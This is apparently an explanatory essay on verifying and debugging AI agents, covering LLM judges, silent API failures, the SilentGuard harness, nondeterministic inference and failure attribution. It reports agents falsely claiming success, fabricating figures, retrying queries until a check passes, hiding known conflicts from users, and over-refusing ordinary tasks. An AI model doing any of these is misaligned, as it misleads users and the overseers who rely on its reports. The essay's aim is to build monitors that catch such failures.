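*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes the strongest case for using models as judges. Its verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, and almost never passes a failed run. Of two older judges, one passed at least 45% of failed runs and the other at least 22%. Switching them to the model that the new verifier runs on helped only modestly, so most of the improvement came from the verifier's design.

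Judges of phone agents also usually agree with people. *iOSWorld* (2026) reports 89% agreement on whether a run succeeded, and *iPrefBench* (2026) reports 97% on a sample of 100 runs. In *EVIDENT* (2026), three judges matched people's labels on 88% to 92% of 126 runs, and one of the four possible labels was "hallucinated success". For comparison, the human annotators in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) agreed with each other 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

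Agents that check each other's work do worse. In *TeamBench* (2026), verifier agents accepted 49.4% of incomplete work and rejected 6.6% of valid work. *PAUSE* (2026) found that a small judge, GPT-5-mini, based its verdicts mainly on the run and made little use of the reference it was given.

These results are compatible with Advani's. Advani's main test left out runs in which the agent gives up and says so, which are easy to grade and raise a judge's overall agreement with people. The more successful judges also had more guidance, such as a detailed list of criteria or instructions to find evidence for each claim. Asking a judge only whether the agent completed the task works poorly when the agent's last message says that it did.

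### Right result, wrong procedure

A judge can also look for problems in runs that a database check has passed. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas gave a GPT-5 judge the company's policy, the expected actions and the full transcript of each tau-bench run. A run still counted as a success only if the agent had also obeyed the policy, described it correctly, done what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Depending on the model and domain, between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed at least one of these conditions.

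| Agent's model, retail tasks | Success by final state | Success with all conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Mistral beat Kimi on the ordinary score but clearly lost on the stricter one. It often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds. GPT-5's errors included telling a customer it would do something and then never making the tool call.

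The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with it on about 94% of them. That is good evidence that its rejections were usually right, but the researchers didn't report a similar check of the runs the judge had passed, so it may have missed violations. GPT-5 was also both the judge and the highest-scoring agent, and judges can favour their own output.

The severity of the violations matters too. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of one model's 58 runs with a perfect score. But in more than half of all the violations it recorded for that model, the agent had sent the customer a message and made a tool call in the same step, which few customers would care about. An airline would need to distinguish these violations from refunds that its policy forbids.

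### 2,080 flags, 120 of them right

Even a fairly accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose an airline's judge grades 10,000 runs, of which 2% are false successes and the rest are good. It catches 60% of the false successes and wrongly flags 20% of the good runs. That makes 120 correct flags and 1,960 false ones, so only 5.8% of its 2,080 flags are right. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each flag will need 104 hours to find the 120 false successes, and the judge will have missed the other 80.

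The flags still have some value, because 2,080 runs picked at random would contain only about 42 false successes. The table shows what would help most.

| Judge | False successes caught, of 200 | Good runs wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 120 | 1,960 | 5.8% |
| Catches every false success | 200 | 1,960 | 9.3% |
| Wrongly flags only 1% of good runs | 120 | 98 | 55% |
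| Same error rates as Yang and colleagues' detector | 174 | 220 | 44% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching every failure. The last row also shows that a detector's alarms can be less reliable in use than in a test. In Yang and colleagues' test, about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful, and 91% of the detector's alarms were right. If only 2% of runs were bad and the error rates stayed the same, more than half of its alarms would be false.

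The same arithmetic weakens one of Advani's headline comparisons. When each method flags its most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. But false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge would have found only about 21% of the false successes in its test runs by flagging a tenth of those runs. The AUROC figures don't depend on the mix of runs, so they give a better idea of the gap.

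### Getting back to the true 2%

The airline's engineers see that the judge flagged 20.8% of runs, which is ten times the true rate of false success. If they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct for it. Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $q_1$ the share of false successes that the judge flags, and $q_0$ the share of good runs that it passes. The flagged share $p$ is then

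$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.208 + 0.8 - 1}{0.8 + 0.6 - 1} = 0.02$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Epidemiologists have long used it to correct for imperfect tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judges and estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$ from outputs that people have labelled.

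The correction works only while those labels describe the current system. Suppose the airline updates its agent, the new version writes longer messages, and the judge now wrongly flags 21% of good runs instead of 20%. The true failure rate is still 2%, but the flagged share rises to 21.8%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives an estimate of 4.5%. If the judge had instead wrongly flagged 19% of good runs, the estimate would be below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that such errors grow in proportion to $1/(q_0+q_1-1)$, which is 2.5 here. It also warns against using one set of labels to compare two models, because the judge may make different mistakes on each.

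The correction also needs many labels. If people label 500 good runs, they can measure the judge's false-alarm rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, which leaves the estimated failure rate of 2% uncertain by plus or minus almost 9 points. If they labelled 500 random runs and ignored the judge, they could measure the failure rate to within about 1.2 points. When failures are rare and the judge is weak, people can measure the failure rate better without the judge, which is then useful only for finding examples.

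Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends prediction-powered inference, which combines the two sources. In its basic form, it takes the judge's average over all $N$ runs and corrects it by the average difference between human labels $h$ and judge verdicts $j$ on a random sample of $n$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(h_k - j_k)$$

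A refined version gives a weak judge less weight. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation is about 0.02 for the airline's judge, and would be about 0.37 for a judge with the error rates of Yang and colleagues' detector.

A judge that agrees closely with people still needs correction. Judges tend to favour long or confident answers, answers in a certain position, and their own. Suppose a judge agrees with people 95% of the time, and most of its mistakes favour long answers. If a new version of the agent writes longer answers that are no better, the judge will score it higher, and with enough runs the difference will look statistically significant. In Arawjo's simulations, on many common measures for numerical scores, the risk of a false finding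 was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a small bias stands out more when there is less random noise.

The airline therefore needs people to keep labeling runs, with a new batch after each change to the agent, the judge or the policy. Some of these runs must be ones the judge passed, because labels on flagged runs alone can't show which failures the judge misses.

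### Reading runs to find out what to look for

All of this assumes that the people who label runs know what a failure is. They often learn this through error analysis, in which they read a sample of runs, note what went wrong in each, and group the notes into types of failure that a judge or a program can then look for. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises them to decide the purpose of the analysis first.

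Kirgis and colleagues narrow a general question step by step. For tau-bench, they looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which better models did worse, and wrote a rubric based on what they saw. Language models applied the rubric, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Of the 25 faulty tasks they found, nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they dropped these tasks, the average share of tasks on which an agent could succeed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some rise was inevitable, since they began with tasks that agents nearly always failed. They recommend testing a finished rubric against human labels on runs that weren't used to write it.

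Yang and colleagues built their detector from the same kind of work, examining 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected and sorting them into 11 types. The largest group, 69%, overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests. The detector checks for the problems they found. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of using these categories from the effect of checking one claim at a time, so either could explain the detector's advantage over the simple request.

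People's standards also change as they read a model's outputs. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use a tool that suggests grading criteria and builds checks from the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. The task was to grade a model's attempts to extract named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. Participants worked out the criteria they needed for grading only as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift.

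Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted their existing ones. Two began by rejecting any answer with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another couldn't decide whether the model should extract "Nike" from the hashtag #Nike, and said "it's hard to know until you see it". One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

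The study tested only nine people, in sessions of about an hour and mostly on a task that wasn't their own, so it can't show how large the effect is in a team that grades every week. But the effect matters for any judge that relies on human labels. If reviewers change a criterion halfway through, their labels mix two standards, and they need to regrade the earlier runs. A particular risk is that reviewers relax a criterion to fit what the model usually does. For example, an airline's reviewers who see the same slightly wrong refund explanation every day may come to accept it, and their measured failure rate will then fall even though the agent hasn't changed.

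## What should a system do with a result that fails a check?

A judge that compares an agent's claims with the trace relies on the trace being right. Suppose an airline cancels a flight and asks its agent how many passengers have refundable tickets. The agent sends the booking system's API two filters, one for the flight and one for the ticket type. If it misnames the second, the API may ignore that filter, count everyone on the flight and return that number with status 200. The agent then reports the number it received, so its answer matches the trace even though the count is wrong.

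Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi call this a silent API failure in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research APIs, and ten returned the unfiltered count at least once. For one query, the chemistry database ChEMBL returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct count. An agent might notice that error, but iNaturalist returned 18,185 instead of 11,212, which looks reasonable. Some APIs also dropped filters with a typo in the value, or returned fewer records than requested. Eleven of the 15 had at least one of these faults.

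### Rules that software can't read

Whether a bad request produces an error depends largely on how the API's publisher states the rules. A schema, a machine-readable description of an API's parameters, can list the permitted values so that software rejects anything else. Many publishers explain the permitted values only in a sentence for human readers. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of rule on commercial APIs from 27 vendors. When the schema contained the rule, all 111 bad requests produced an explicit error. When the rule appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 bad requests failed silently. In one people-search API, the accepted term was "vp", and a search for "vice_president" returned no results and no error.

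Nearly all the honest errors came from Monid, the service the researchers are affiliated with and used to reach the vendors. The comparison therefore shows what a validator can do with a good schema, but gives little evidence of how the vendors' own servers would have responded.

In 41% of the 94 runs that ended with no results, the agents told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. They tried another search term in 11 runs, but none worked. When Li and colleagues added the accepted values to the schema, failures on one parameter fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. An airline could make the same change to the tool descriptions it gives its agent, but it would have to know the accepted values, which the researchers could find only by trial and error.

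### Two more questions for the same API

Nothing in the airline's wrong count shows that it is wrong, but the harness can test it by sending two more queries. Let $N$ be the count the API returns, $A$ the condition "on the cancelled flight" and $B$ the condition "has a refundable ticket". Every passenger on the flight either has a refundable ticket or doesn't, so

$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A)$$

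Suppose the flight has 200 passengers and 50 of them have refundable tickets.

| Query | Correct API | API that ignores ticket type |
|---|---|---|
| On the flight, refundable | 50 | 200 |
| On the flight, not refundable | 150 | 200 |
| On the flight | 200 | 200 |
| Do the first two add up to the third? | Yes | No, they add up to 400 |

This count identity is a metamorphic relation. The harness tests it for each condition in the query, so a query with three conditions requires six extra queries.

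The identity can also fail on a correct API if some records are incomplete. If ten passengers have no ticket type on file, the API may return 50, 140 and 200, and the check raises a false alarm. *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing* (2025) describes a database testing method that avoids this by splitting the records three ways, with a separate query for missing values. SilentGuard, the system that Dip and colleagues built around the count identity, uses only the two-way split.

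### Warn the agent or withhold the number

When a count fails the identity, SilentGuard repeats the request once. If the new count fails too, the harness removes the number and tells the agent that the count couldn't be verified. The agent can try a different query or answer that the count cannot be determined. If the agent reports an unverified count anyway, the harness rejects the answer, and after two rejections it answers "cannot be determined" itself.

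Dip and colleagues compared this with gentler responses. Agents had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions, using a server that returned only totals. In the faulty runs, the server made the same kind of mistake on every call, such as ignoring a filter or treating "and" as "or". The table gives averages for seven open-weight models and for three stronger ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna.

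| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers in faulty runs, open models | Wrong answers in faulty runs, GPT-5.6 models | Correct answers without a fault, open models | Correct answers without a fault, GPT-5.6 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 70.2% | 84.9% | 92.1% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 42.8% | 86.3% | 71.8% |
| Warning, and the agent may say it can't determine the count | 18.2% | 27.8% | 83.5% | 78.7% |
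| Harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 0.5% | 84.9% | 98.1% |

The warning alone did almost nothing for the open models, although they seem to have registered it. After a warning from an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and they mentioned the warning in 40% of their wrong answers. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found the same pattern when they corrupted web search and calculation results. When two Qwen models passed on a corrupted calculation, they had noted the conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of those runs, and had often written down the correct value. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated corrupted search results or calculations included a warning to the user. Telling agents to verify conflicting results helped a little, reducing the share of corrupted calculations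 they passed on from 40.2% to 30.4%.

Agents may answer anyway because the task asked for a number and because training has rewarded guesses over "I don't know". Allowing them to abstain removes some of that pressure, but they can't use that option well without evidence that the result is unreliable. When no check had been run, 73.3% of answers were still wrong, even though the prompt told agents not to trust APIs blindly and allowed them to say the count couldn't be determined.

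Blocking also works better when the judge has more evidence. When an LLM judge saw only the API's response and the harness blocked whatever the judge found suspect, 70.8% of answers were wrong. When the judge also saw the results of the extra queries, this fell to 6.1%. When the harness gave that better-informed judgement to the agent as advice instead of blocking, 71.2% of answers were wrong.

Even when models have both evidence and permission, the outcome depends heavily on the model. Sol gave wrong answers in 2.3% of faulty runs and Luna in 45.1%, and the open models ranged from 0% to 59%. A company that tested its warnings on one model could lose most of the protection by switching to another. When the harness withheld the count, no model exceeded 4%.

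Hiding the failed count also matters. In one variant, the harness accepted only verified counts but left the failed count visible, and wrong answers rose to 8.8% for the open models and 33.9% for the GPT-5.6 models. In about half of the open models' wrong answers, the agent had kept changing its query until a different count passed the check, then reported that count.

Asking the model to run the check itself was no substitute. When asked to do this, the GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers in only 4.5% of faulty runs, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they refused to answer most of those tasks. The experiments on these three models are harder to verify than the rest because they ran on an internal platform at the drug company Genentech, which doesn't allow the researchers to release the logs.

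### Fewer wrong answers, and fewer answers

SilentGuard rarely finds the right count when the API is faulty. In 95.8% of the faulty runs, the open models said the count couldn't be determined. Correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, partly because one fault disrupted the extra queries but left many of the original counts right.

How much this matters depends on how often the API fails. Suppose it fails on 250 of 1,000 questions. At the rates measured for the open models, agents with no check would give about 680 right answers and 220 wrong ones. With SilentGuard, they would give about 640 right and 20 wrong, and leave about a third of the questions unanswered. Withholding is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong answer probably does that much harm to an airline deciding how much money to set aside for refunds.

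The extra queries roughly doubled the time for a faulty run, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds, and nearly tripled the number of tokens, because agents kept trying other queries. An LLM judge took 47.2 seconds. Stopping at the first condition that fails would catch as many faults with 2.3 extra queries per faulty result instead of 5.2.

A harness could also repair the count by calculating it another way. On the faults it was designed for, this version gave the right count 57.3% of the time and a wrong one only 3.0% of the time. Dip and colleagues then wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the harness alone on 216 tasks. The repairing version returned 79 right counts and 102 wrong ones, while SilentGuard returned 41 right and 53 wrong. The repairing version also marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, so a user would have had more reason to believe them than an ordinary wrong answer.

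### Faults that add up

SilentGuard's 53 errors came from faults that keep the identity true. Suppose the booking API searches for the word "refundable" anywhere in the ticket type, so it also matches "non-refundable". It would count 200 refundable tickets and 0 others, which add up to the correct total of 200. Any API that makes the same mistake consistently will pass the check. If the agent forgets one of the filters, a correct count for the wrong question will also pass.

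Dip and colleagues also tested agents on nine real APIs after changing one filter name in the documentation. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% for the open models and from 57.8% to 8.9% for the GPT-5.6 models. The count identity contributed little to the reduction. SilentGuard also compares each request with the API's published list of parameters, and that check alone reduced the open models' wrong answers to 21.0%.

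Rejecting a bad request before it reaches the API also lets the agent correct it. The open models' correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%, whereas in the catalogue experiment they had mostly abstained. The remaining errors were concentrated in APIs such as NCBI's gene database, where filters go inside a search string that the parameter list doesn't describe. There, 57% of answers were still wrong, compared with 6% for the biodiversity database GBIF.

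Checking parameters against a list of valid ones also misses a valid parameter with a badly formatted value. When the documentation for iNaturalist gave the wrong date format, 97.1% of unguarded answers were wrong. SilentGuard changed the date and checked whether the count changed, which would show that the date filter was working. This reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct. A few wrong answers passed because the live total changed between the two queries.

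### Who gets to stop the agent

In his IEEE Spectrum article on quiet failures, Varun Raj argues that monitoring needs a supervisory layer that can delay a decision, block it or route it to a person. SilentGuard is a small version of such a layer, and the comparison with warnings is good evidence that the layer needs to be able to block decisions.

Blocking results on an uncertain check also stops good work. If the airline blocked every run its judge flagged, it could stop 1,960 good runs to prevent 120 false successes. Kaynar and colleagues had this problem with an early monitor that asked a language model whether an agent had made up its answer. Of the monitor's 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

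They replaced it with a monitor that mainly uses code to compare the agent's figures with the tools' outputs. If a figure doesn't match, the agent is told to revise its answer and can resubmit once, so a mistaken veto needn't be final. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor helped much less when a tool returned only part of the data, because a total calculated from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received.

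*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) makes the strongest case for warnings. Its system learns what normal results look like, such as that prices are positive. When a result breaks such a rule, the system keeps the result and adds a warning with a list of other tools the agent could use. Across four models, agents completed 28.1% of tasks with injected faults, up from 10.9%. Without the list of tools, the warning made no difference.

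That list probably explains much of the disagreement with the SilentGuard results. In most of Panthi and Abdelfattah's cases the agent had an alternative to try, while the catalogue agents had only one server, which made the same mistake every time. Even there, naming possible recovery tools in the warning reduced wrong answers to 37.2%, though mainly because more agents abstained. Warnings can also do harm. On tasks with no fault, the warnings in *Outcome Monitors* came with five extra successes and five extra failures, so the average success rate did not show the added failures.

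SilentGuard addresses the objection by blocking a result only when a false alarm is very unlikely. It estimates the false-alarm rate of a learned rule that has held on $n$ good examples as $1/(n+2)$, and withholds a result only if this rate is at most 1%. A rule with 50 good examples has an estimated rate of 1.9%, so the harness only warns. No learned rule in the experiments had the 98 examples needed to block, so the cutoff is largely untested. In a separate trial on 80 multi-step tasks, withholding results based on learned rules gave a success rate of 32.1%, compared with 33.5% for warning. Blocking too readily did little harm there, but it could do much more in a business whose faults are rare.

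Repeating a request can help when a fault clears by itself. When a fault affected only the first call to a tool, sending every request twice gave a 60.4% success rate, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But it also repeated bookings, payments and messages an average of 2.36 times per run. An airline's system could safely repeat a query about a refund, but repeating the refund itself might pay the customer twice.

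None of these experiments sent a withheld result to a person. Reporting "cannot be determined" is an honest way to fail, but someone at the airline would still need time to answer the question and a source other than the faulty API.

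## Once something is known to be wrong, how is the cause found?

When a harness withholds a count or a judge flags a refund message, someone still has to find out what went wrong. Engineers usually start by reproducing the failure so they can experiment on it. This is harder with a language model because it draws its tokens at random. An engineer who resends a customer's prompt may get a good answer. In practice, answers vary even with the temperature set to zero, which should remove the randomness.

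### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. The usual 64-bit format holds about 16 significant digits. The exact sum of 0.1 and $10^{20}$ needs 22, so the computer rounds it to $10^{20}$. As a result,

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \quad\text{but}\quad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

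The example comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. A model adds up thousands of numbers to score each token, and adding them in a different order usually changes only the last few digits of the score. If two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards is based on a different text.

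Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Many engineers had assumed that the order changes because a GPU's processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, but when the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical down to the last bit. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example in which a request needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, the GPU splits the sum between two processors to save time and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If three other requests arrive with it, there is enough work to keep both processors busy without splitting, so one processor computes $((a+b)+c)+d$. The server would give the same answer again if it received exactly the same batch, but a customer can't control who else is using the service.

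Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The company then rewrote the kernels (the small programs that run on the GPU) so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

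### The price of a repeatable answer

The fix slows the server down because the fastest way to divide up the work depends on the batch size. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual kernels, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one.

Two popular open-source programs for running models, SGLang and vLLM, have since added deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with two of SGLang's three attention kernels, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The mode also lets users repeat runs at higher temperatures by setting a seed. The *Batch Invariance* page in vLLM's current documentation still describes the feature as a beta.

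Busy commercial services have good reason to leave deterministic modes off. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch must use the slower kernels. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. Their system keeps the fast kernels and controls the batch instead, processing each prompt alone and then padding the batch to a fixed size while it generates the answers. It achieved 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels, but it guarantees deterministic output only on the same hardware and software.

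Even the deterministic modes don't always give identical results. A server may split a long prompt into chunks or reuse cached work, and either can change the order of additions. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared raw token scores bit for bit under such variations. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations they tested matched every time. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category of test. Their own engine matched in all 5,488 comparisons, though it runs more slowly than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. A mismatch in the scores doesn't necessarily change which token the model picks, so these tests are stricter than most debugging requires.

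A deterministic mode can also hide the fault engineers are looking for. Anthropic's compiler fault depended on the batch size and on which operations ran nearby, so switching to deterministic kernels could easily have made it disappear. If a model invents a refund in 5% of runs, fixing the seed lets an engineer study one of those runs closely, but measuring the rate still takes many runs with different seeds.

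### Replaying a recorded run

To debug an agent, an engineer needs to reproduce the tool results as well as the model's output. If the trace includes the full prompts and tool results, the engineer can replay it in several ways.

| Replay | What it can test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat one model call with its recorded input | How often the model makes this mistake at this point | Ignores what happens afterwards |
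| Run the agent with recorded tool results | Whether a new prompt or model behaves better on the same information | Has no result to return if the agent makes a new call |
| Run the agent with live tools | Whether the agent can finish the task now | The data may have changed, and actions have real effects |

A replay with live tools is a new run. Suppose the airline's agent failed because the booking system was briefly returning incomplete records. An hour later the records are complete, the replay succeeds, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the agent made a random mistake. If the original run issued a refund, the replay might issue another. Engineers can avoid a duplicate refund by running the replay on a test copy of the database, provided they can restore it to its state at the time of the failure.

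A successful replay is also weak evidence because some failed runs succeed on a second attempt whatever the engineer changes. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) took runs that automatic checks had flagged and reran each one from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. This recovered 45% of the failures, but simply sampling again recovered 16%. An engineer who corrected one step and saw a single replay succeed could easily credit the correction for a success that would have happened by chance.

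An investigator can test whether a step caused a failure by replaying the run many times with and without a correction to that step. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) changes one step, runs the agent forward from there repeatedly, and compares how often each outcome occurs. If a run succeeds in 16% of unchanged replays and 45% of corrected ones, detecting a difference that large with 80% power takes about 36 replays of each kind, according to the sample-size formula for evaluations. This is practical for one important failure but not for thousands.

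### Searching through a list of changes

Replay helps when a single run went wrong. When a system has become worse in general, the cause is often a recent change its engineers made.

Ablation means removing one component at a time and measuring what changes. Anthropic's engineers used it to find the harmful word limit in Claude Code's system prompt. Each component needs a separate test, and with 64 components and a 5% significance level, about three that have no effect would appear to have one by chance. Ablation can also miss a cause that is duplicated. If a prompt contains two instructions to be brief, removing only one may have no effect.

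Bisection is much quicker when the changes have an order. Suppose the airline's assistant was fine before a series of 64 changes and is worse after them. An engineer tests the version with the first 32 changes. If it is already worse, the bad change is among those 32. Otherwise, it is among the rest. Each test halves the number of possible causes, so six tests are enough to find the bad change.

This works well for a crash, because a single run shows whether a version is good or bad. For a small decline in quality, each of the six comparisons requires a full statistical test. In the earlier example, detecting a fall from 70% to 67% took about 1,880 questions, each answered by both versions. Six such comparisons with fresh questions would need about 22,560 graded answers.

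The errors also add up. Each test has an 80% chance of detecting the decline when it is there, and a 97.5% chance of not reporting a decline when there is none. (The other 2.5% of a 5% significance level consists of false improvements, which don't mislead this search.) If the very first change is the bad one, every version the engineer tests contains it, and the chance that all six tests are right is

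$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

If the last change is the bad one, none of the tested versions contains it, and the search finds it with probability $0.975^6$, or about 86%. Averaged over all 64 positions, the search finds the right change only 49% of the time. When it fails, it still returns a change, with no sign that it is the wrong one.

To be right 95% of the time, the engineer needs each test to be right about 99.15% of the time, which takes roughly 5,460 questions per comparison, nearly three times as many. The engineer can also remove the suspected change from the current version and test once more to check the result, since removing a change that didn't cause the problem is unlikely to appear to fix it.

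Bisection has a different problem when changes interact. Suppose changes 10 and 40 are harmless separately but harmful together. Bisection will identify change 40, because the decline begins there. Removing it will help, but change 10 stays in place and may cause trouble with some later change. Similarly, a search for the cause of Anthropic's compiler fault would have identified the change that removed an old workaround, not the fault that the workaround had been hiding.

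Bisection can fail when the changes are independent settings, the fault comes from two of them interacting, and the engineer tests each half on its own. If 64 settings are split evenly at random, there is a 51% chance that the two end up in different halves. Both halves then look healthy, so the engineer can't tell which one to keep searching. Checking every pair would take 2,016 tests.

### Which step made the agent fail?

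An agent's failed run can also contain dozens of steps, any of which might be the cause. Reading them all takes a long time, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. They call a step a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, they choose the earliest:

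$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\}$$

Here $\tau$ is the original run, $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run with step $t$ corrected, and $Z$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Three experts read the logs and judged which step in each run met this definition. Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of getting GPT-4o to find the same step. The table gives averages over their two groups of systems, with and without GPT-4o being given the right answer to the task.

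| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Choose the half of the log with the mistake, and repeat | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The third method is bisection, with a judge instead of a test choosing which half of the log to search, and one wrong choice ruins the search. None of the methods was much better than guessing at finding the step that caused the failure, and their accuracy fell close to zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. Their results were more useful in aggregate. On one well-developed system, all three correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures, which would at least give a developer a place to start.

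GPT-4o is an old model now, but part of the difficulty was missing information. The logs recorded each agent's output but not its input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21% of the 184 cases. They built a new set of 220 failures with complete traces. Their method found the right step 17% of the time when the agents' inputs and the system's configuration were hidden, and 30.3% of the time with the full trace. Letting it re-run the system to test possible causes raised this to 33.3%. In all these tests, the method was given the right answer to the task, which engineers investigating a silent failure often don't have. Without that answer, the last two figures fell to 26.1% and 27.6%.

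Other groups have trained models for this job or tried to classify errors better. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes *AgenTracer* as an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on about 2,500 failures with labelled steps. According to *CatchBench* (2026), *AgentDebug* combines a list of error types, organised by the agent's modules, with 200 failures that experts annotated. Expert labels are slow to produce. The three experts in Zhang and colleagues' study spent about 84 hours on their 184 runs.

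### When the benchmark gives the answer away

One way to label the causes of many failures with little effort is to cause the failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed, so they knew the cause of each failure from the start.

But an inserted error may leave traces that a natural one wouldn't. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs, all by an agent that plays a text game. A simple classifier that looked at the words of each step separately found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%. Xu and Gao also noticed that in 310 of the runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step because of how the creators had inserted the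 error.

Small models fine-tuned on these labels scored between 99.7% and 100%. When Xu and Gao added relevant reasoning to the later steps and left the error unchanged, the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9 points. A developer choosing a debugging tool by its benchmark score would have picked one of the fine-tuned models, which had mostly learned to detect where the reasoning ended.

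A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with natural ones. Another word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% on it overall. The classifier did better on inserted errors (65.7% to 48.1%) but much worse on natural ones (20.0% to 54.5%). Scores on natural failures are the better guide for debugging a real product, though this test had only 55 natural failures.

### An early mistake that a later step could have fixed

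These scores also depend on the assumption that every failure has one correct answer. Suppose one of the airline's agents misreads the fare rules at step 4 and calculates too large a refund. A second agent, which checks refunds, approves it at step 9. Correcting either step would have prevented the overpayment, so which one counts as the cause depends on how "cause" is defined.

| Approach | Where it places the cause |
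|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Step 4, the earliest decisive error |
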